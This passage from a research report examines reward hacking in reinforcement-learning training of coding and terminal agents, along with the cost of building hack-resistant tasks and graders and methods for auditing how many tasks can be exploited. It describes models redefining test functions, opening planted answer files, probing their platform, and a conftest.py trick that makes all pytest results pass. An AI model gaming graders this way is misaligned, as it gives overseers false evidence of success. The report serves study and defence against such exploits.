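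Part of that increase would occur even with a fixed ratio, because any exploit eventually makes up all the passes on a problem that the model never solves honestly. But another 14% of the answers were correct and still redefined the function. A correct answer earns the same reward with or without the redefinition, so a fixed ratio would have kept such answers very rare. The model had evidently begun to redefine the function on problems that it could solve.

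### Many exploits that each work on a few tasks

Scattered errors affect training much less. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 basic Python tasks with two sets of tests, doing five runs of 400 steps with each set. One set was the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Before training, Zhang took 16 attempts per task from the untrained model and flagged 77 tasks because the original tests accepted programs that the larger set rejected.

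Training with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than training with the larger test set, but the two versions did about equally well on 292 held-out tasks. The version trained with the larger test set was 0.20 points ahead, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang scored the held-out tasks with the larger kind of test set, which should favor the version trained on it. So for this model and this length of training, hardening those 77 tasks would have added almost no ability, though it would have made the reward curve accurate.

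The accepted wrong programs followed the fixed ratio fairly well, making up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the start and the end of training. They were concentrated in the flagged tasks, where they made up 45.9% of rewarded attempts, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang's check before training predicted which tasks would have the most of them, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and repairing the worst 18 test suites would have removed about half. Roughly half of the programs counted as wrong were actually wrong, and the rest failed the larger test set for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits.

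In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that the larger test set rejected. These programs still didn't become more common. Wrong programs were already present in samples from the untrained model, and on the task with the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. They looked like honest attempts with bugs and shared no trick that the model could learn.

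Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang trained both for 800 steps without seeing growth, but could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the original tests did slightly more harm in one model family and slightly less in another. All of these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a common trick that they could not.

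*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a case between these extremes. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable graders, but struggled to get Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat at all through reinforcement learning. The gap between the exploitable and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from ordinary bugs rather than cheating.

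EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploit types, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of problems with 13 new types without being asked, while Qwen3-32B stayed below 5%. But Qwen3-4B learned to redefine run_tests in every run, so the variety of exploits probably also matters. Li and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why Zhang and Khalifa and colleagues got very different results. They argue that editing a test file works on any task, while a gap in one task's tests helps only on that task, but they have not tested this explanation on language models.

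### Costs beyond the wasted training

A model that learns to exploit its grader can also get worse at the task. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, some models stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before, and the cheating carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks. The same thing happened late in some of the run_tests experiments. Exploits can also affect later models. If a developer selects training examples by whether they pass an exploitable grader, the exploits end up in the next model's fine-tuning data.

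Reward hacking can also lead to misbehavior outside programming. Li and colleagues and Zhang both cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic also found that penalizing hacks identified by a perfect detector reduced this generalization. Zhang points out that buggy programs that pass weak tests don't involve the cheating that seems to cause it. If so, a task with a gap in its test coverage should count less toward a limit on exploitable tasks than one whose test file the model can overwrite, even if both inflate the reward by the same amount.

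Fixing exploitable tasks later may not undo their effect on the model. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which switching to the true reward cut the hacking rate to 3% but left the learned ability to hack in place.

### What share is tolerable

None of these language-model experiments varied the share of exploitable tasks in the training mix while keeping everything else the same. The share was 31% in every run of Zhang's study, and 100% in the experiments on editing the tests and redefining run_tests. Because the exploits also differed, these results can't show how the effect of exploitable tasks changes between 31% and 100%.

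Li and colleagues came closest to testing this with a variant of the multiplication setup. They started from a model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems, and varied only the number of problems on which the grader accepted that answer. On the other problems, the grader accepted no wrong answers. When half of the problems were exploitable, the model ended up with fewer exploits than separate copies of the model for each problem did. When all of them were exploitable and the learning rate was the higher one, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by about 43 percentage points.

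This suggests that clean tasks discourage a model from exploiting the others, but only if it tries the exploit on the clean tasks and fails. In another version, the model gave the wrong answer mostly on the problems where it was accepted, so the other problems did little to discourage it. Likewise, if a model can recognize which environments have a writable test file, adding clean tasks of a different kind would probably not help much.

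A single percentage of exploitable tasks is a poor target. In a set of 1,000 tasks, unrelated gaps in the tests of 300 may do little harm to a small model in a short run, but one exploit that works on 300 could do much more, especially early in training, when the pass rate is low. It would be more sensible to set a limit for each exploit separately, based on how the share of tasks it works on compares with the model's pass rate. The evidence doesn't support knowingly leaving in place any exploit that tampers with the grader.

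A low starting rate does not protect against an exploit shared by many tasks, and it makes the exploit hard to notice. If the model uses an exploit in 0.09% of attempts, there is about a 1.4% chance of seeing it in 16 attempts at one task. Sixteen attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would produce about 14 examples. A developer can find the exploit by looking for a repeated trick across all the attempts, but may dismiss each example as an oddity when reviewing the tasks one at a time.

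One clean training run is also weak evidence. Gupta and Joshi report 10 otherwise identical runs on math problems, graded by a model judge, of which 5 collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A developer could measure what share of exploitable tasks training can tolerate for a particular model and exploit. Each run in the run_tests setup took about three hours on four GPUs. Testing six shares with three runs each would take 216 GPU-hours, or about $430 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The result would apply only to a 4B model and one simple exploit. For a large model on long tasks, the same experiment could cost more than repairing the exploit.

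## What it costs to build a task and its grader by hand

Building a task without exploits takes people's time, as does repairing an exploit. Developers and their suppliers rarely publish what they pay for this work, so most available figures come from interviews, job advertisements and press reports.

### Prices of tasks and environments

Barber and Denain interviewed nine of their 18 sources on calls and the other nine in writing. Some of the sources are buyers at "neolabs", younger model developers such as Cursor, which also build their own environments. The range of $200 to $2,000 per task came from a startup founder, and a neolab researcher said it matched their experience, so a seller and a likely buyer agree on it. The founder thought $20,000 for one task was possible but rare. Prices that high come up for especially complex software tasks. A neolab researcher had seen contracts of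 $300,000 to $500,000, which would cover 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each.

Environments are often priced separately. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. Vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and a lab can reuse the copy for later models. Barber and Denain also give a figure of $20,000, but they took it from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, so the estimate has only one source. The figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack comes from a single interviewee.

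The tasks that use a replica share its cost, which is *F* in the cost formula. If each replica supports 200 tasks (an assumed number), the website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. A cheap replica can also be too poorly made to be useful. One lab researcher complained of buggy websites that vendors had generated with language models.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights multiply a task's price by four to five. A task that costs $400 when the vendor can sell it to several labs would cost $1,600 to $2,000 if sold to only one. That difference alone spans most of the quoted range. Because it pays for secrecy and lost sales, a high price is weak evidence that a grader is hard to exploit.

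In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize sells RL tasks, argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should not spend much less than $500 on a task, given the compute they spend training on it. They predicted a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, some months later, were still below $2,000.

In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), the chief executive of Halluminate, a startup that sells training environments for financial work, says the company has annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures and four of the top five closed-source US labs as customers. If revenue is about $50 million and every task sells for $2,000, the company would have to deliver 25,000 tasks a year with nine employees. So either outside experts do most of the work or prices are well above $2,000,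 and probably both. The chief executive also estimates that the complexity of the company's environments has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful for training frontier models. If labor rose in proportion, a price from early 2026 would be far too low by the end of the year.

### What the experts earn

Advertised pay is a second way to estimate costs. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cited a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Most advertised rates are lower. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed a median of $50 an hour on its page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, based on its own count of 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150.

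Rates for the same kind of work also differ between platforms. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, offers ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. All of these figures leave out the vendor's margin and the cost of managing the workers, and they also cover work other than building tasks.

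### The steps and how they grow

A task author first writes the instruction, sets up the environment and produces a reference solution that shows the task is possible. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience reviewing for Terminal-Bench, recommends instructions of about two paragraphs, because every extra requirement is one that the tests might miss. The reference solution should derive the answer from what the model can see. If it jumps straight to the answer, the author may have relied on information that the instruction leaves out. The hours this step takes depend on the subject and hardly change with how robust the grader must be.

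Writing the grader takes longer when it has to resist cheating. In one task Bercovich wrote, the model had to install Windows XP in a virtual machine. The grader searched the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 system files, compared a screenshot with reference images of the login screen, and looked for a picture file that exists only if the installation created the right user account. To cheat, a model would have to fake all three pieces of evidence. The task was left out of Terminal-Bench because it ran too long, with the installation alone taking 30 to 60 minutes.

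The next step is a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the solution. A founder told Barber and Denain that this matters for hard tasks because, if the model never succeeds, a successful blind solve shows that the task is possible. The cost depends mainly on how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI notes that annotators judged around 90% of the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified to take under an hour for an experienced engineer who knows the code. A blind solver who doesn't know the code would need more time.

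The next step is an adversarial review, in which a person or a model tries to cheat. Bercovich recommends running a "please hack" version of each task, giving the model some information about the tests, and then reading its attempts. The review has no clear end point, because finding one exploit doesn't show that no others remain. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task for reward hacking takes many iterations.

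Each exploit found leads to a revision, which must then be checked against honest solutions. In *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, at least two reviewers solve every task independently, and none sees another's judgment before completing their own. If they disagree, someone else repairs the task and the same reviewers verify the new version. They must also agree on how the grader should treat precision, data types and the order of results. Each repair therefore takes the time of at least three people, one to make it and two to check it.

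Adversarial review, revision and rechecking repeat until the reviewer stops finding exploits, so their cost grows with the required robustness. Most of the work on the instruction and the reference solution is done once. The blind solve is also done once, unless a revision changes what the task requires.

### Review effort in known task sets

The best-documented example is a screening of existing tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described how 93 software developers with Python experience checked 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, the larger original set. Three experts reviewed each problem independently, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and the company kept 500. That is about 5,100 reviews, or 55 per developer and 10 per problem kept. Assuming half an hour per review, each problem kept took about five hours of checking. At $120 an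 hour, that comes to about $610, which doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

These hours did little to prevent cheating. OpenAI wanted to remove tasks with vague descriptions, unreliable setups or tests that rejected correct fixes, and these faults mostly cause false negatives. That may be why Rajan later found patches that passed the tests on some of these tasks without behaving like the reference fix. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in 2026 after finding more faults.

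Other projects save expensive reviewers for the tasks that pass cheaper checks. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) reviews its multilingual programming tasks in four layers, in order of cost. Automated checks run every time an author changes a task, and two rounds of human review cover the tasks that pass. The second round independently repeats the first and also looks for overlap with existing tasks. The reviewers rejected about 25% of the tasks they saw. *TerminalWorld* (2026) contains 1,530 tasks based on real command-line work, but its four expert reviewers checked only 200 of them by hand.

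The main Terminal-Bench releases rely on many contributors, and more than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. Merrill and Shaw (2025) describe substantial manual and model-assisted verification of every task in version 2.0. In its call for contributions to version 3.0, the project asked contributors to get an idea approved before building it and then to revise the task with reviewers. Bercovich recalls that the reviewers rejected the first several proposals. The project offered contributors acknowledgment in the release, so its budget would understate what the same labor costs a company.

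The work continues after release. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Version 4.1 followed in November with more grader fixes and hardening against reward hacking, according to Snorkel AI's *Data development*. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.0 had problems caused by later changes to software packages, websites or other outside resources. A lab that buys a task once has to pay for such repairs itself or put them in the contract.

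### A budget for one task

The budget below covers a moderately hard command-line task with its own environment, including one round of adversarial review. All of the hours are assumptions. The pay is $120 an hour, the highest rate PYMNTS gives for software engineers.

| Step | Assumed hours | Cost at $120 an hour | Repeats in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and environment | 3 | $360 | No |
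| Reference solution | 2 | $240 | No |
| First version of the grader | 2 | $240 | No |
| **Building** | **7** | **$840** | |
| Blind solve | 1.5 | $180 | No |
| Adversarial review | 2 | $240 | Yes |
| Revision | 1 | $120 | Yes |
| Recheck with honest solutions | 0.5 | $60 | Yes |
| **Checking** | **5** | **$600** | |
| **Total** | **12** | **$1,440** | |

Each further round adds 3.5 hours, or $420. With three rounds, the task costs $2,280, and checking rises from 42% to 63% of the total. The extra rounds protect the grader better, but this calculation doesn't measure by how much, and later rounds may find fewer exploits than the first.

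Rejected tasks also cost money. Reviewers rejected 25% of tasks for *Terminal-Bench-LILT*. At that rate, if a rejected task costs as much as an accepted one, which is probably too pessimistic, each accepted task costs $1,920 with one round and $3,040 with three. At the job board's median rate of $50 an hour, the costs are $800 and about $1,270. Most of these figures, which exclude any vendor margin, fall within the range that Barber and Denain's sources gave.

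At $50 an hour, $200 buys four hours, which is less than the table's estimate for checking alone, so tasks at the bottom of the price range probably share an environment, come from a template or get little checking. At the top of the range, $20,000 buys about 167 hours at $120 an hour, or about four weeks of an engineer's time.

The split of costs between steps changes when the task is hard for people. If a research-level mathematics problem takes one expert 20 hours to write and a second expert 20 hours to solve blind, it costs $6,800 at the $170 an hour offered to physicists, and the blind solve accounts for half. The hours are again assumptions, as is applying a physicist's rate to a mathematician. The grader may only have to compare the final answer with a key, so adversarial review adds little if the answer is hard to guess.

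Long office tasks can need both a blind solver and a reviewer who looks for exploits. Shao describes one of Halluminate's benchmark tasks, which involves revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the deal terms change. The solver has to read much of this material, and the reviewer has to look for ways to produce a plausible document without following the latest terms. Practicing deal professionals wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 88 tasks.

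### Why quality control limits the supply

Paying for more hours doesn't automatically produce more good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said the difficulty of scaling up at the required quality kept revenue from growing.

The labor market fits this account. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters of experts, says in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Environments* (2026), that it pays its experts over $4 million a day. At $50 an hour, that would pay for 80,000 hours of work a day, though only part of that work goes into building tasks. Mercor also claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*.

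It's harder to make sure that these people do careful work. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that it's hard to motivate contractors and to check that they aren't just using language models. Bercovich says the most common problem in submitted tasks is instructions written by a language model. Such instructions are easy to recognize, but a weak grader is not, because it accepts the reference solution just as a strong one does. The manager has to pay someone to attack the grader, and a reviewer who reports no exploits may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all.

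Paying workers by time can make this worse. A contractor told Bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over and tripled the number of workers. This is one person's account, and the work may not have involved graders. Under such terms, an extra hour spent looking for exploits would be unpaid.

A larger workforce also creates more work for reviewers. They have to keep standards the same across authors and compare each new task with a growing collection of old ones, which is why the *Terminal-Bench-LILT* team built one model-based reviewer just for that comparison. If the best authors do the reviewing, they write fewer tasks.

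Vendors may not use experts well even when experts are available. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (With Examples)* (Wright, 2026), a guest post by a researcher who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, lists the labs' frustrations with vendors in its introduction, including a lack of domain experts and a failure to read the model's attempts.

Software can do some of the reviewing. Buchanan and colleagues had language models collect evidence about each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, name a likely defect and propose a repair, while a script reran the reference solution. A person approved every change. Their reported precision and recall imply that the system flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were eventually repaired. A maintainer who read only the flagged tasks would have skipped 54 tasks, eight of them defective. These figures may overstate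 the system's accuracy because it helped choose which tasks to repair.

In a second test, on 34 tasks from another benchmark, people reviewed every task, whether or not the system had flagged it. They confirmed 12 of the system's 14 flags. They also found problems it had missed, including a wrong reference answer in a biology task and a question with two plausible answers.

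## Measuring how many tasks in a set can be exploited

A developer with thousands of tasks has to budget for repairs before knowing which tasks need them. Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of how many do. The model fees are low, but the estimate depends heavily on how good the attacker is and how carefully someone checks its apparent exploits.

### One audit, step by step

In the audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 each task's bug report, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labeled as the solution it must not submit. The model wrote up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran those rated 7 out of 10 or higher against the real tests, and 25 of 127 patches passed, covering 14 tasks.

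In June 2026, Rajan reported 14 exploitable tasks out of 49, or 28.6%. The November revision added a check that compares each passing patch with the reference fix line by line. Another model then writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results. The check found that every passing patch on three of the 14 tasks was the reference fix, which left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%.

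The attack cost $1.43 in model fees, or about three cents per task. All of the attacks and checks on these tasks, including reruns with a stronger model, cost $14.36, or about 29 cents per task. These figures exclude Rajan's time and a few hours of computing to run the tests.

False alarms of this kind are common. When Rajan withheld the 30 lines of the reference fix from a stronger attacker, 31% of the attacker's passing "exploits" were the reference fix. Verdicts from a stricter test suite also need checking. Zhang overturned 6 of 20 such verdicts.

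Rajan repeated the audit on R2E-Gym, a set of programming tasks built for training. Of 20 sampled tasks, 16 gave a usable result, and on 4 of those the grader accepted a supposed exploit. On two of the four, every passing patch described the same approach as the reference fix, so the patches may have been correct, and Rajan had not kept enough of the files to test them. Between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks were therefore exploitable.

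Rajan also looked for signs that models were using the exploits, but found only weak evidence. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks flagged in June than on other tasks of similar difficulty. When Rajan instead flagged random tasks matched for difficulty, about 8% of the draws produced a gap at least as large. With the three false alarms removed, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, which a quarter of random draws matched.

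Pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks flagged by a stronger attacker than on other tasks, but most of that gap arose because the flagged tasks were easier. An audit can flag a task only if the attacker passes it, and tasks that one model can pass tend to be easier for other models too. The gap was modest among tasks the attacker could pass. A higher pass rate on flagged tasks is therefore poor evidence that an audit has found real exploits.

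### The attacker's share of the result

Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, compared with 11 for Sonnet 4. Across its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 35 different tasks. Rajan's counts imply that it exploited 21 of these in every run, 8 in two runs and 6 in only one.

Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey has missed. With three runs, a standard estimate of the number still unseen is

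2/3 × (tasks found once)² / (2 × tasks found twice)

which here gives 2/3 × 36/16 = 1.5. A fourth run of the same attacker would probably have found few new tasks, so the developer would do better to spend the money on a different attacker. The formula can't predict what a different attacker would find.

The exploit rate also depends on what information the attacker gets. Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8% of the tasks when it had the 30 lines of the reference fix, and 32.0% without them. It could read the tests in both cases, so even the lower figure is probably higher than the share that a model in training would exploit.

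Zeng and colleagues ran a comparison on 102 Terminal Bench tasks before any hardening. The table shows the percentage of these tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Attacker | Unhinted | Hinted | Grader-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3 | 46.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The measured share of exploitable graders in the same set of 102 is 37% or 100%, depending on which model attacks them and what information it has. For a training run, the most relevant figure is the unhinted rate of a model at least as capable as the one being trained. The grader-aware rate is more of an upper bound, and with these models it is too close to 100% to help a developer choose between task sets.

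### Sampling error and missed exploits

Even with a fixed attacker, a sample of 49 tasks gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 42% for 14 exploitable tasks out of 49, and about 13% to 36% for 11 out of 49. For the R2E-Gym sample, the range is roughly 4% to 50% because the count itself is uncertain. Sonnet 5.5's three runs differed by only one task, but they all used the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is not evidence about tasks outside the sample.

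These intervals also assume a random sample. Rajan used the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order, minus one whose reference fix failed, so all 49 come from two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories. If tasks from one repository tend to share weaknesses, the true uncertainty is larger. A developer should draw tasks at random from every environment in the set.

If a sample contains no exploitable tasks, the developer can still put an upper bound on the rate. If a share *p* of a large set is exploitable, the chance that *n* random tasks are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. The bound is 6% after 50 clean tasks and 1% after 300.

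Both calculations count only the exploits that the audit can find. If it flags a share *d* of the tasks that are really exploitable, and someone has removed the false alarms, then

true rate ≈ observed rate / *d*

and the upper bound for a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). To estimate *d*, the developer can run a more thorough audit on some of the tasks that the first audit cleared.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 terminal tasks and samples 300 of them. The results in this example are invented, but the cost of $1.12 per attempt is the average from a study of 89 terminal tasks, described below.

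1. Three unhinted attempts per task cost about $1,000. They flag 48 tasks, and a reviewer finds that three of these are honest solutions. That leaves 45 exploitable tasks, or 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 20%.
2. The developer picks 60 of the cleared tasks at random and has a stronger model attack each one 20 times, for about $1,340. It exploits six of them, or 10%.
3. The corrected rate is 15% + 85% × 10% = 23.5%, so the first audit found about 64% of the exploitable tasks.

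The full set would then contain about 1,175 exploitable tasks. The interval for six out of 60 is 5% to 20%, which puts the corrected rate anywhere from 19% to 32%, or about 950 to 1,600 tasks, before counting the uncertainty in the 15%. At the earlier budget's $420 per task for a round of human review and revision, one round on each exploitable task would cost between $400,000 and $670,000. Spending another $1,000 or so to narrow that range is easy to justify.

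If the first audit had found no exploits in the 300 tasks, the upper bound on the share of exploitable tasks would have been 1%, counting only exploits that audit can find. Dividing by 0.64 to account for the exploits it misses raises the bound to about 1.6%. The second audit also misses some exploits, so the corrected figures are still too low.

### Five sets of terminal tasks, counted three times

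The largest audit covers five collections of command-line tasks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SETA, which has 1,376 automatically generated tasks. Overlapping teams have published its results three times. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received each task's instruction and a prompt urging them to look for shortcuts, but not the grader's code. They made more than 40,000 attempts, about 22 per task, and 395 tasks showed at least one apparent exploit. A second round of attacks, with automatic classification and spot checks by hand, confirmed exploits in 331 of those tasks.

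| Publication | Tasks audited | Exploitable | Share | Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 17.8% | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 16.4% | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 22.0% | 47 of 89 |

The totals differ because the collections overlap. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20, so the total of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates. Without them, the June share would be 17.4%, which closes only about a fifth of the gap to October.

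The rest comes from a larger count of exploitable tasks. The June and October papers both report 238 in SETA, but the count for the other collections rose from 85 to 171. Zeng and colleagues describe the same three attacking models and the same 3,632 successful exploits as the earlier papers, so the increase is not evidence that attackers improved between June and October. They don't explain the increase in their account of the audit. The new total of 409 is higher than the 395 candidates from which Bercovich and colleagues started.

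Separate evidence suggests that the lower count missed exploitable tasks. Zhong and colleagues later had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 77 Terminal Bench tasks three times each. At least one attempt passed on 43 of them, while the audit had flagged only 28. About 10% of the passing attempts were probably honest solutions, so the true number is somewhat below 43. If all 28 flagged tasks were among the 43, the audit had found roughly two-thirds of them. This attack found more exploitable tasks with three attempts per task than the audit had with about 22, which suggests that the attack prompt or the confirmation step had limited the audit.

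Results on the SETA tasks suggest a higher detection rate. Zeng and colleagues took 155 tasks that the audit had confirmed as exploitable and attacked them again, three times each. GPT-5.6-Sol exploited 89.0% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.0% and Opus 5 99.4%. However, these tasks are probably easier to exploit than the ones an audit misses, because similar models had already exploited them. A developer who hasn't measured *d* could reasonably try values between 0.6 and 0.9 for an attacker of this kind.

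### Screens that need no attacker

Fuzzing tests a grader with generated wrong answers. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, starts from tasks with known answers and changes the responses in set ways, such as adding a contradictory answer or leaving out a required field. A stricter grader scores the same responses, and a developer inspects the ones that only the more lenient grader accepts. The procedure runs on an ordinary computer without a model or GPU.

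Ray planted bugs in most of the graders he tested, so their high error rates, 56% to 87% on wrong responses, show only that fuzzing can find such bugs. His results for existing software are more informative. The open-source math grader math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked final answer.

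A count of zero accepted wrong responses can also be misleading. A widely used validator for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the fuzzer never reached the checks it was supposed to test. A developer should therefore also record how many responses the grader could parse.

Corrupting a correct solution is a way to test graders for tasks with more complex outputs. Rajan made 780 wrong outputs by altering the reference outputs of 40 scientific computing tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, for example by scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a result whose key columns contained no valid numbers. An attacking model that had up to an hour per task had failed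 on four of these five tasks and had not finished the fifth.

Removing part of a reference fix gives a similar test for code. In the audit described in *Veritas* (2026), the tests for 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, still gave full marks to the reference fix after one block of changes was removed. Rajan's attacks, which made one attempt with access to the tests and one without, found exploits on only 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. These results are compatible because an incomplete fix that passes reveals a gap in the tests, but a model may never produce that fix, and some of the removed blocks may not matter much.

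Sampling the model that is about to be trained shows which gaps it will reach. Zhang's 16 attempts per task were enough to find the leakiest test suites because wrong programs were common in them. Rare exploits need far more attempts. *SimHack* (2026) estimates the rate on each problem from 1,024 samples for a grader whose run_tests function the model can overwrite, and from 256 samples for another loophole. If a model uses an exploit in 0.09% of its answers, as Qwen3-4B did before training, 256 samples have about a 21% chance of containing an example and 1,024 have about a 60% chance. Taking 1,024 samples is affordable for short programming answers, but it would cost about $1,000 per task for an agent task that costs a dollar per attempt.

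### Planted exploits

Another approach is to put known exploits into tasks and record which models use them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) has models play text games with access to a simulated file system, which may contain a hidden file with the answer or game code with a bug that the player can exploit. The software flags each use automatically, so the count doesn't rely on a model judge.

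Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same with 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, a note saying not to explore it, and software that logs every access to those files. Five models attempted each task under five versions of the prompt. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500, which is where the $1.12 per attempt comes from. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files on 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. A general warning not to use unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol but raised it to 59.8% for Gemini.

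These rates measure how often the models cheat rather than how many tasks can be exploited, since every task has an exploit by design. They also exclude any exploit the researchers did not plant, so they are lower bounds on cheating. A model's rate for one kind of exploit does not predict its rate for another. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file, but it exploited the planted bugs in 28% of its runs.

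A developer can use the same method to measure an audit's *d*, by planting exploits in some tasks and counting how many the attacker finds. The developer has to tell the attacker to cheat, because otherwise the result depends on both its ability to find exploits and its willingness to use them. Files containing the answers are probably easier to find than a gap in a test suite, so a *d* measured with planted answer files is likely to be too high for subtler exploits.

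### Exploitable tasks and exploited ones

The share of tasks that can be exploited is a poor measure of how often a model gets rewarded for wrong work. To measure that, Rajan examined attempts that had passed their tests and that other researchers had then used to train a programming model. Of 873 such attempts, each on a different task, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes and 91 to be harmless differences such as formatting. When a second model also reviewed them, the rate of wrong fixes was 6.4% if both models had to agree and 10.5% if either one's verdict was enough. No person checked the models' verdicts.

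Writing the scripts and running the tests for these figures cost $45.88, or about five cents per attempt. In a second training set, from R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 26 of 485 attempts, or 5.4%, to be wrong.

The rate was much lower for DeepSWE, where Rajan confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from five leading models, although 8% of the tasks had a known exploit. The 0.9% is a lower bound because Rajan counts a patch only after running it shows a difference in behavior and it has gone through several model reviews. The models were also being evaluated on these tasks, and training on them could raise the rate.

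*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, says that many kinds of environment flaws were first found in the model's rollouts, not in code review. In 25 environments, the model probed the platform itself, for example by trying to shut down the program that ran its commands. But rollouts from training can also miss flaws. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that an attacking model searched the environments and found many exploits that had not appeared during training, and that each new round of checks found more.

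## Repairs that many tasks share

An audit may find 1,000 exploitable tasks but far fewer flaws, because the tasks in a set often share the code that runs the tests and records the reward, and one flaw in that code can expose them all. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches benchmarks for such flaws. On nine of ten benchmarks, it produced exploits that earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

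The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is a nine-line file named conftest.py. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads any file with that name. The grader restores the official test files but leaves other files alone, so a model can add a conftest.py to its patch that turns every test result into a pass. One rule against such files would protect every task in the set from this exploit.

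### What a shared repair costs per task

For *N* tasks, a shared repair costs

*F*/*N* + *m*

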